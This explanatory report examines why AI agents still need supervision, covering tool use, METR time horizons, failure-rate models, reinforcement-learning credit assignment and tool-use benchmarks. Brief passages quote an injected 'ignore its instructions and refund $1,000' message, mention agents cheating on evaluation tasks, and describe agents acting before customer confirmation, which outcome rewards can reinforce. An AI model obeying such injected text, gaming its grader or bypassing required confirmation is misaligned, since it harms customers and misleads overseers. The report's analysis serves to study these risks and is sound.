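# Tool use, continual learning and reinforcement training as obstacles to autonomous AI workers

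## What an AI agent is and what working alone would require

An AI agent is a language model that operates other software to carry out a task. On its own, a language model only produces text, and nothing outside the conversation changes. When it is connected to a search engine, a code editor or a company's order system, it can look things up, run programs and alter records. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and prepare reports, but people still assign the work, answer the agents' questions, correct their mistakes and check what they produce.

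Three technical problems might account for this dependence. Agents may use their tools unreliably, learn little that lasts from their work, and get only a weak signal in training about which steps of a long task were right. How much each problem explains is an empirical question. The word "agent" covers rather different things, so it helps to define it first.

Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) found no standard definition of an AI agent and compared two from leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that chooses its own next step but needs human help every ten minutes is an agent by Anthropic's definition and hardly one by OpenAI's. Anthropic's definition is the better starting point because it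 describes a mechanism, while OpenAI's assumes the independence that is in dispute.

### One refund, step by step

Turning a chat model into an agent is a small step. A developer writes a control program around the model, describes the functions the model may use, and runs the whole thing in a loop. When the model outputs an ordinary sentence, the program shows it to the user. When the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its arguments, the program runs the function, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. The model has no direct access to the systems the functions act on, such as a database. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses the next step, from "workflows", in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance and the model only fills them in.

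Handling a customer refund is an example of the loop. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated shop with a database of orders, functions for reading and changing it, a written policy, and a second language model that plays the customer. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions.

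She gives the goal in her first message. The agent's input already contains the shop's policy and descriptions of the tools. The policy requires the agent to establish who she is first, so it calls a tool that looks up her account by name and postcode and returns an account number. Another call fetches the order, including its status and the price of the bottle, $54.04. The shop allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, and she has asked for both. The agent therefore looks up the cheaper beds and chairs, calculates that the exchange would save her $41.64 and the return $54.04, and asks her to choose. She prefers whichever saves more, so the agent lists the details of the return, waits for an explicit yes, and makes the only call that changes anything. This call uses the shop's function for returning delivered items, and its three arguments are the order number, the bottle's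 item number, and the identifier of the credit card to be refunded.

The agent has to choose the right arguments as well as the right function. A wrong item number can send back the wrong article, and a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error message instead of a refund. If the call succeeds, the order's status changes to "return requested" and the agent tells her so. That message contains no tool call, so the loop stops. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists other common exits, including an error and a cap on the number of turns. If she had asked for something the agent's other tools could not do, the agent should have called the tool that transfers the conversation to a human. The full record of an attempt, with every message, call and result, is called its trajectory.

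### What lasts and what does not

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. Its context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. The harness is everything else that makes the model an agent: instructions, tools, permissions, memory files and the control program. A lesson can be stored in any of these places, and where it is stored determines how long it lasts.

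Suppose a human supervisor joins the conversation with Mei Davis and explains that the shop refunds leaking bottles without asking for them back. The correction stays in the context for the rest of the session, and the model can act on it. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the information and examples in its context while its weights stay the same. The context is lost when the session ends. The order keeps its new status because that is stored in the shop's database, but the agent will start with the next customer without the rule about leaking bottles unless the harness saves it to a memory file or somebody adds it to the policy. The weights change only when the developer retrains the model, perhaps months later, and the training data may not include that conversation.

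A line of notation in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from a series of assignments, covers everything that outlasts the session:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the harness retains, e for the experience available to learn from (tool results, feedback, rewards), and U for the procedure that turns this experience into a changed agent. If the weights are frozen, all lasting learning has to go into s. Continual learning means improving later work by changing either θ or s while keeping earlier abilities. Changing the weights risks catastrophic forgetting, in which later training destroys a large part of what the model could do before.

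*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to, and whether information persists between sessions. Each can vary without the others. A system with a large context window still has no long-term memory if every session starts from scratch. A harness can carry a long task through a small window by summarizing as it goes, but the summaries may omit something the agent needs later.

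Reinforcement learning is one way for developers to change a model's weights. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. For example, in the simulated shop, Yao and colleagues give a score of 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain both dollar figures, and 0 otherwise. They use the score for testing, but a developer could train a model on a similar one.

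Such an outcome reward is easy to compute but doesn't show how the agent reached its result. The agent scores 0 whether it misread the order, got the sum wrong or named the wrong card. Working out which step caused the failure is the problem of credit assignment, and Chen and colleagues argue that a single score at the end becomes less informative as the number of steps grows. Yao and colleagues point out that the agent could also score 1 after breaching the policy, for example by issuing the return without waiting for the customer to say yes.

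### What a delegated worker must do

Mei Davis is present throughout her refund and can answer questions, but in full delegation a person hands over a job and leaves. A chat system only needs to give good answers, because its user decides what to do with them. An agent left alone at the refund desk would need to do more, and some of those further requirements fall outside the three technical problems of tool use, continual learning and reinforcement training.

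| Requirement | At the refund desk | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Act correctly in live systems | Choose the right function and fill in the right order, item and card, customer after customer | Tool use |
| Notice and undo errors | Find that it has returned the wrong item and put this right before the customer complains | Mainly reinforcement training, partly tool use |
| Ask at the right moment | Put the choice between return and exchange to the customer, without asking what the order record already shows | None of the three, though training can help |
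| Stay within its authority | Decline a refund that the policy forbids, however the customer words the request | None of the three, though training can help |
| Improve with the job | Apply the rule about leaking bottles next week | Continual learning |

Noticing errors belongs mainly under reinforcement training because the agent has to check a result, recognize that it is wrong, and change course, and a score for the final result carries little information about those steps. It also involves tool use, since the agent can discover its mistake only by reading what its tools return. Recovery depends partly on the environment as well. The simulated shop allows one return per order and has no function for cancelling it, so an agent that sends back the wrong item cannot fix the mistake even if it notices immediately.

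Knowing when to ask for help is harder to assign to one of the three obstacles. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang list as open questions when an agent should consult its user and how it can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes training Claude models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. But the common reasons Anthropic's coding agent stops include a vague request, a choice between two approaches that the person may want to make, and a missing password, which better tool use would not supply.

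How much authority an agent should have is a separate question from how competent it is. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. An agent that makes every tool call correctly could still issue that refund. A developer can limit the risk in the harness by withholding the refund function or capping the amount, but the business also has to decide how much to entrust to the agent at all. OpenAI advises having a person oversee sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. If most human supervision turned out to consist of answering questions and granting permission, the three technical problems would explain less of it.

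Whether an agent must improve on the job to work alone is also debatable. Lassiter and Bent reasonably treat learning and autonomy as separate dimensions of an agent. A refund agent that never learns anything could run unattended for years if the shop's products, rules and customers stayed the same. If they change, someone has to keep correcting the agent or rewriting its instructions, which amounts to supervising it.

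### What "needs a supervisor" means

Engineers have long graded how much a machine does by itself. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins its history of these scales with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote operation of undersea equipment, and includes the standard levels of driving automation. Feng and colleagues grade AI agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work, a collaborator shares it, a consultant gives advice and preferences when the agent asks, an approver only clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions, and an observer can only watch the agent and switch it off. They argue that the level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action.

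The effort supervision takes depends mostly on when a person steps in. One option is for someone to approve each action before it happens. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a system in which a developer marks a function, such as cancelling an order, as needing approval. When the model calls that function, the run pauses and saves its state, then resumes once somebody has approved or rejected the call. An automatic policy can also make the decision, so that the action is still supervised but not by a human. No marked action takes effect without a decision, but unless a policy decides, someone has to be available to end each pause. Feng and colleagues also warn of rubber-stamping, in which a disengaged user approves requests without proper care.

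A person can instead let the agent run, watch it, and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic argues that effective oversight does not require approving every action, only that the person can intervene when it matters. To do that, the person needs a readable account of what the agent is doing and enough time to act on it, but a refund can go through before anyone can read the tool call. Interruption therefore suits a long job with reversible steps better than a short one that ends in a payment.

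The remaining form is to leave the agent alone and check only the finished work. This takes the least human time when checking is easy. Software is easier to check, as Anthropic observes, because people can run it and see whether it works, whereas verifying work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A final check also comes too late to stop money from going to the wrong card, and a reviewer who looks only at the database will not see that the agent acted without waiting for confirmation.

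Separating these forms makes it possible to define "needs a supervisor." Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a user then increases their involvement each round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The test measures the least involvement the agent needs to reach that rate. Their procedure covers help during the task, but checking the work afterwards should count too. By this definition, an agent needs approval for each refund if it gets refunds right often enough only with those approvals. It can work alone if it gets them right often enough with nobody approving, interrupting or checking. The required success rate depends on how much a mistake costs the business.

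An AI agent may have a supervisor without needing one. Anthropic's coding agent, for instance, asks users to approve each action by default, so some approvals happen because nobody has changed the setting.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about that need and its causes comes from several sources. Theory can show how errors accumulate over many steps and how much an agent can learn from a late reward, if the theory's assumptions hold. Benchmarks such as the simulated shop measure how often an agent succeeds under repeatable conditions. Training experiments compare a model before and after a change, so they can show whether a particular reward or a later update to the weights helped or hurt. Experiments that freeze the weights and vary the memory or skills in the harness show what the harness itself can contribute. Trials on whole professional assignments test whether an agent that can do the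 parts of a job can also produce work that an employer would accept.

Records from deployed agents show what happens with real users and real consequences, including how often people intervene. Incident reports show that a kind of failure can happen, but not how common it is. Practitioners can point out obstacles that no test yet covers, though their claims, such as that these gaps will take a decade to close, are matters of judgement.

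Capability tests and deployment records can give different results without either being wrong. The usual capability test, Anthropic notes, involves no human interaction and no real-world consequences, so a high score may not carry over to a refund desk with impatient customers and real money. A deployment record reflects the user's caution and the product's design as well as the model, and people sometimes interrupt an agent that would have succeeded on its own.

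## What theory predicts about long tasks, late rewards and repeated updates

An agent that gets nearly every step right can still fail most of its long tasks. Suppose that a task takes n steps, that the agent makes a mistake at each step with probability e, that mistakes at different steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then succeeds only by getting every step right, so the probabilities multiply:

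P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The refund for Mei Davis took about six steps. An agent with a 1% error rate per step would complete refunds like hers about 94% of the time, 100-step tasks about 37% of the time, and 460-step tasks about 1% of the time.

### Recovery from mistakes

It is too harsh to assume that one mistake ruins everything. An agent that writes a faulty program, runs it and reads the error message gets another try. If the agent catches and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes before they do lasting damage, only the unrepaired ones count:

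P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If the error rate per step, e, is 1% and the agent recovers from 90% of its errors, r, then about one step in a thousand causes an error it never fixes. The agent completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without recovery.

Arithmetically, repairing half of all mistakes helps exactly as much as making half as many. Recovery can still matter more than raw accuracy, because it may be easier to achieve. To complete the 100-step task 90% of the time without repairs, the agent would have to get 99.9% of steps right at the first try, using only what it knew at the time. A repair can come later, once a tool result has shown what went wrong. An agent that errs at 5% of steps but repairs 99% of its errors would still complete the task about 95% of the time. Repairs take extra steps, which can also go wrong, but at an error rate of 1%, even five-step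 repairs would add only about five steps to the hundred.

All this assumes that the agent can notice its mistakes and that the environment lets it undo them. Chen and colleagues cite research in which models without outside evidence to check against did not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting it. In the simulated shop, r is zero for the return because the agent cannot cancel it, and an average over all steps hides this.

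The formula without repairs is easy to test. For tasks of the same kind, the logarithm of the success rate should fall linearly as the number of steps grows, and a clear bend would refute the formula. The version with repairs also requires that one mistake does not make others more likely. An experimenter could check this by inserting a mistake early in a trajectory and seeing whether the agent does the later steps as well as usual. If the agent tends to copy mistakes from its own context, much of the benefit of recovery disappears.

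### The half-life hypothesis

Real tasks are not divided into equal steps, so researchers have mostly measured their length in human working time. In the METR study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mainly software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. METR is a research organization that tests how much AI systems can do by themselves. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

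Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. This is the compounding-error model with minutes in place of steps. Success then decays with the length of the task, t, as a radioactive isotope decays with time, and the 50% horizon T₅₀ is the agent's half-life:

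P(success) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Setting the left side to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). The hypothesis also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work in a row. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord took a constant failure rate as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many necessary subtasks and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The shape of the curve alone does not show that agents recover poorly. The formula with repairs also gives exponential decay as long as r stays the same throughout the task, so an agent could recover often and still have a constant failure rate. A constant rate would show only that the agent gets neither better nor worse at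 avoiding failure as it goes along. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

Human success seems to fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded at about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. People may be better at correcting themselves, or the figures may mix strong and weak performers, with the strong ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

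Among the agents, the predicted ratio was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results, but it fits later models less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figures for Opus 4.5 on the original set of tasks. The blog post *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* gives METR's 80% horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and notes that the 50% horizon was too long for METR to measure accurately.

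| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent with a constant failure rate | T₅₀ | 0.32 × T₅₀ | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

A low ratio means that the success rate drops early, then declines slowly as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 completed half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but failed a fifth of those that take 27 minutes. The 27-minute figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to let it work unsupervised.

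### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. The researcher Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, k, to the exponential:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the scale. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of about 0.15 between the two horizons, which is closer to the recent figures. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to that of people because its ratio was unusually low, and he was puzzled that its k was much the same as that of other agents.

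The curve cannot establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. A falling rate would help anyone delegating long jobs, because an agent that had survived the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. But the average curve can flatten even when the failure rate on each task is constant. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Averaged over both kinds, the agent has an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 91 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The curve flattens because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy kind.

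Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original article. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a suitable mixture of constant-rate tasks would exactly produce any success curve of the form METR fits, if the curve's ratio is 1/4 or less. The ratios for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both meet that condition. They therefore do not rule out a constant failure rate within each task, although they do rule out a single half-life for all tasks if the measurements are sound.

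There is direct evidence that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent built on GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, attempted tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours several times each. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had had a 50% chance of success, six attempts would all have succeeded on only about one task in 64. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. According to Zhao's summary of their work, an agent's repeated runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

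Repeated runs can also help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two attempts at an hour of work will both succeed exactly as often as one attempt at two hours of the same work, however hard it is. The curve for "two successes out of two" should therefore match the single-attempt curve at twice the task length. If the failure rate falls during a task, the matching length will be more than double, because two first hours are riskier than a first hour followed by a second. If the rate rises, the matching length will be less than double.

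Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no case in which the factor was reliably above two. For the five leading models in the original data, it was reliably below two, which points to a rising failure rate. In METR's current, larger set of tasks, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. On the tasks that people had actually been timed on, the factor was not reliably below two for any of the ten leading models.

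The test assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued. These are strong assumptions, and Zhao, who worked alone and left much of the derivation to AI assistants, acknowledges that they cannot be verified with the data. The factor could also fall below two simply because difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time. Experimenters would have to run agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths to settle the matter. Until they do, time horizons are weak evidence for or against recovery. Time horizons show more clearly that an agent's failures cluster on particular tasks, so a person who knew which ones could supervise those and leave the rest to the agent.

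### How far to trust the longest horizons

The ratios also depend on how METR draws its curves. METR (2026) explains that it fits each model's results with

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

where β controls how steeply success declines. The 80% horizon is then T₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/β). This curve requires near-certain success on very short tasks, and agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute or two. To accommodate those failures the fitted curve becomes flatter everywhere, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

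A METR analyst measured the size of the effect for Claude Opus 4.6 by replacing all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record was strictly better. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from roughly a tenth to more than a fifth. Part of the gap between recent models and Ord's 0.32 may come from a few odd failures on easy tasks and the shape of the curve.

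METR has too few long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which raised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. None is longer than 30 hours. METR now warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound. Even below that limit, the choice of tasks can shift a result by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

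The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where it has no timings, it uses its researchers' guesses, and it estimates that 80% of these are within a factor of four. Errors of this size tend to make the 80% horizon too low and, for the strongest models, the 50% horizon too high, which further lowers the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. The figures can also change depending on how METR treats runs in which an agent cheats, a problem related to how agents are trained.

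The measure is still useful, but it is easy to misread. A 16-hour horizon describes how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can work by itself, and agents are often several times faster than people. The tasks are self-contained, precisely specified and automatically scored, and the people who set the times had no background knowledge of the tasks, like newly hired staff. METR (2026) also reports that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen.

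Work without supervision often requires success rates well above 80%, where models of failure predict very different horizons. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies about 50 seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve gives, and that the data don't show which curve is right. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. We therefore don't know how long a job an agent can do almost without fail, even for models whose 50% horizon is well measured.

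### One score for a whole attempt

Training might be expected to remove these failures, but long tasks also make training harder. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the weights θ to raise the expected reward J(θ), where R(τ) is the reward for a trajectory τ. Write π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) for the probability that the model gives to its next token aₜ (a word or part of a word) after the history hₜ. The direction in which to change the weights, called the policy gradient, is

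∇J(θ) = E[ (R(τ) − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ]

The sum runs over all the tokens the model wrote, and E is the average over many attempts. The formula comes from writing a trajectory's probability as the product of the model's probabilities for its own tokens and the environment's probabilities for the tool results. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on the weights, so they vanish from the gradient, and the developer doesn't need a mathematical description of the shop or its customers. The baseline b is a number subtracted from every reward. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all trajectories always add up to one, but a good choice of b reduces random variation.

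GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts. The model tries the same task several times, and each attempt i receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The training procedure raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one, within limits on the size of each update. In the usual arrangement for agents, described in *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the reward is 0 or 1 and all the tokens the model generated in an attempt share the same advantage.

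Suppose the model attempts the refund eight times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so every token of the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and every token of the seven failures about −0.38. One failed attempt may have identified the customer, fetched the right order and offered her the choice correctly before naming the wrong card. The update discourages all of those steps equally. If the successful attempt skipped the customer's confirmation, the update encourages that omission as strongly as everything the agent did right. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit, gives the example of a wrong tool call at the third turn that receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

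When all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight contains at least one success only about 8% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸). The 460-step task above has this 1% success rate, so the errors that accumulate over a long task also remove most of the signal that could teach the agent to avoid them. The developer can use larger groups, but at a 1% success rate it takes 69 attempts to have an even chance of seeing one success. Starting with shorter or easier tasks takes less compute, if what the model learns on them carries over to longer or harder ones.

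Uniform credit can still work because its errors partly cancel. A helpful step will appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so over many attempts, training will encourage it on balance. But this can take a lot of attempts. Suppose half of all attempts include a certain step, which raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%. Among N attempts, luck alone produces a difference of about 1/√N between the success rates of attempts with and without the step. The step's ten-point effect is as large as that random difference after about 100 attempts. A one-point effect would take about 10,000. Long trajectories can contain many steps with effects this small, though similar steps in other tasks also provide evidence about them.

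### At most one bit per attempt

Information theory sets a limit that no training procedure can get around if it uses only the final score. Let p be the probability of success, R the pass-or-fail result, and W whatever the developer wants to find out, such as which turn caused a failure. The information that R carries about W cannot exceed the uncertainty in R itself, which is at most one bit:

I(R; W) ≤ H(R) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≤ 1

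A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, which happens when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, a result carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because the developer could nearly always have guessed it. Zhang mentions a set-up for training agents on software problems in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Identifying one faulty turn among 64 equally likely ones takes six bits. Six pass-or-fail results could provide that much information only if each attempt were designed to rule out half of the remaining turns, and ordinary training attempts are not designed that way.

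The limit applies to the score, not the trajectory. The trajectory may include an error message from the payment system that shows which argument was wrong, and a person reading it might find the mistake in seconds. Training on outcomes alone discards this information. This loss is central to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's criticism of such training, and several newer methods try to use the information by giving credit to individual steps.

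Zhang proves that even a complete written record of an agent's actions and their results can leave open whether a step helped or did harm. Suppose a payment server is busy on half of all days, the record does not show which, and the agent happens to wait before paying on exactly the busy days. Every payment succeeds. Waiting may have been necessary on the busy days and would have been harmless on the others. Or it may have been unnecessary on the busy days and would have made the payment fail on the quiet ones. Both possibilities produce identical records, but waiting helps on average in the first and hurts in the second. The developer can tell them apart by restoring the situation before the step and trying both waiting and paying immediately. That is practical with a simulated shop, whose database can be reset, but mostly impossible with a live customer.

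The one-bit limit is a theorem, but its practical importance is open to doubt. A model begins reinforcement learning with much knowledge from earlier training, and a few bits may be enough to bring out an ability it nearly has. The account also assumes that the score is correct and arrives only at the end. It would be much weaker if agents trained only on final scores improved about as much per attempt on 100-step tasks as on 10-step tasks, given similar starting success rates.

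### When new training damages old abilities

Suppose the shop now wants its agent to learn the supervisor's rule that customers may keep leaking bottles and still get a refund. If the developer trains the rule into the weights, the change may also affect how the agent handles pet beds. Let L_old and L_new be the losses on the old and the new task, which measure how badly the model does on each, and let g_old and g_new be their gradients, which point in the direction of steepest increase. A training step of size η on the new task moves the weights from θ to θ − η g_new. To first order, the old loss becomes

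L_old(θ − η g_new) ≈ L_old(θ) − η (g_old · g_new)

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the old task improves too. If they are perpendicular, the old task is unaffected. If they conflict, the product is negative and the old loss rises. For example, suppose a model has two weights, with g_old = (1, 0) and g_new = (−0.5, 1). The product is −0.5, so a step of size 0.1 lowers the new loss by about 0.125 and raises the old one by about 0.05.

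Unrelated tasks need not conflict much, since a model has billions of weights and two gradients can easily be nearly perpendicular. Conflict is more likely where situations look alike but call for different actions. For example, leaking bottles and unwanted pet beds both lead to refund requests, and an update that makes the agent less likely to ask for the bottle back may also make it less likely to ask for the bed back.

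This first-order account misses the damage to a model that has fully learned the old task. Such a model sits at a minimum of L_old, where g_old is zero, so the formula predicts no damage. The damage comes from the curvature of L_old around that minimum. For small movements, the old loss rises with the square of the distance the weights have travelled, so ten equal steps in the same direction do about a hundred times the damage of one. Once the weights have left the minimum, g_old is no longer zero and conflicts with further steps in that direction. Repeated updates can therefore do serious harm even when each one looks harmless.

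Mixing old examples into the new training reduces the conflict. In the two-weight example, a step along the sum of both gradients lowers both losses, by about 0.05 for the old task and 0.075 for the new one. But the developer must still have suitable old examples and know which abilities to protect.

The derivation assumes small steps and a loss that reflects what people care about. Researchers could test it by measuring the two gradients before an update and checking whether the old loss rises when the gradients conflict. If models forgot just as much when the gradients agreed, the forgetting would need another explanation. Finding out how much models forget in practice requires experiments that retrain them.

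### Lessons stored as text

Writing the rule about leaking bottles into a memory file avoids this kind of damage. The weights don't change, so when the note isn't in the context, the model gives every output the same probability as before. If the note turns out to be wrong, the shop can delete it.

When the note is in the context, though, it can influence everything the agent does. Suppose leaking bottles make up 5% of cases and the note raises the agent's success on them from 40% to 90%. Overall success rises by 2.5 percentage points. If the agent also misapplies the note to 3% of the other cases and fails them as a result, those failures take away about 2.9 points, which outweighs the gain. A note can also go out of date, contradict another note, or be missing from the context when the agent needs it.

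An agent that writes its own notes also faces the credit-assignment problem. After a failed refund, it must decide which step to blame. If it knows only that the refund failed, the one-bit limit applies, as it does in training. It can learn more by reading the error messages, but it may still draw the wrong lesson. A wrong lesson in memory is worse than a one-off mistake because the agent may repeat the error with every later customer. Those errors are not independent, so the compounding-error formula would give an inaccurate estimate of the risk over a whole day's work.

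Frozen weights therefore prevent forgetting only while the notes are out of the context. An experimenter can check whether the notes cause harm by running the same model with and without them on unrelated tasks. If the model does worse with the notes, they are interfering with abilities that the weights still contain.

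## Benchmark tests of tool use

The compounding-error model treats all mistakes the same, but some are much easier to notice than others. An agent handling Mei Davis's refund could go wrong in at least seven ways, and someone who checked only the shop's database afterwards would miss several of them.

| Failure | In the refund | Visible in the final database? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Calls the exchange function when she has chosen the return | Yes |
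| Wrong argument | Calls the return function with the pet bed's item number | Yes |
| Misread result | Takes the chair's price for the bottle's and tells her the wrong option saves more | Yes, if she then chooses that option |
| Lost track of state | Forgets that the return has used up the order's one request, and promises her the exchange too | No, if the shop's software refuses the exchange |
| Broken rule | Issues the return before she has said yes | No |
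| Failure to ask | Picks the return for her without asking which option she prefers | No, if the guess is right |
| Stopping too early or too late | Says the refund is on its way without calling the function, or goes on to change her other orders | Yes |

To choose a tool and fill in its arguments, an agent only has to write one correct call. The other failures mostly depend on what the agent read or did earlier, so testing for them requires a simulated system that changes as the agent works.

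### Checking calls and checking databases

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) first tested single function calls. Each question gives the model a request and descriptions of functions, and the grader compares the model's call with a list of acceptable functions and arguments. In some questions, none of the functions fits and the model should not call any. Later versions added multi-turn conversations with simulated systems, such as a file system. For these, the grader also compares the system's state with the state a reference solution produces. In some conversations, the user leaves out a necessary detail, and the agent should ask for it instead of inventing it.

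The current version has 5,106 graded items, according to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work. Multi-turn conversations make up 30% of the overall score, and "agentic" tasks, such as web search, make up another 40%. An agent that could only write single calls, even perfectly, would therefore score at most 30%.

BFCL's users follow a fixed script. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, such as Mei Davis, and improvises from hidden instructions. These cover who she is, what she wants and how she would choose between a return and an exchange. The agent can learn this only by talking to her. The grader takes a fresh copy of the database, applies the changes that the task's author wrote down, and compares the result with the database the agent left.

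Later versions of τ-bench are harder. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, so the agent must guide the customer through steps that only the customer can take on their phone. The rules for τ³-bench's banking tasks are spread across a large collection of documents, where the agent must also find some of its tools. Shepard and Salimans (2026) point out in *AutomationBench* that each task still stays within one application, while office work often involves several.

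### Succeeding every time

A business that hands over its refund desk needs the agent to succeed with every customer. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^8, the probability that all eight attempts succeed, of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The compounding-error model uses the same multiplication for steps instead of attempts. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a success rate of 50%, pass@8 is 99.6% and pass^8 is 0.4%. Pass@k is relevant when someone can pick out the good attempt and discard the rest, which a refund desk can't do because it gets one attempt per customer.

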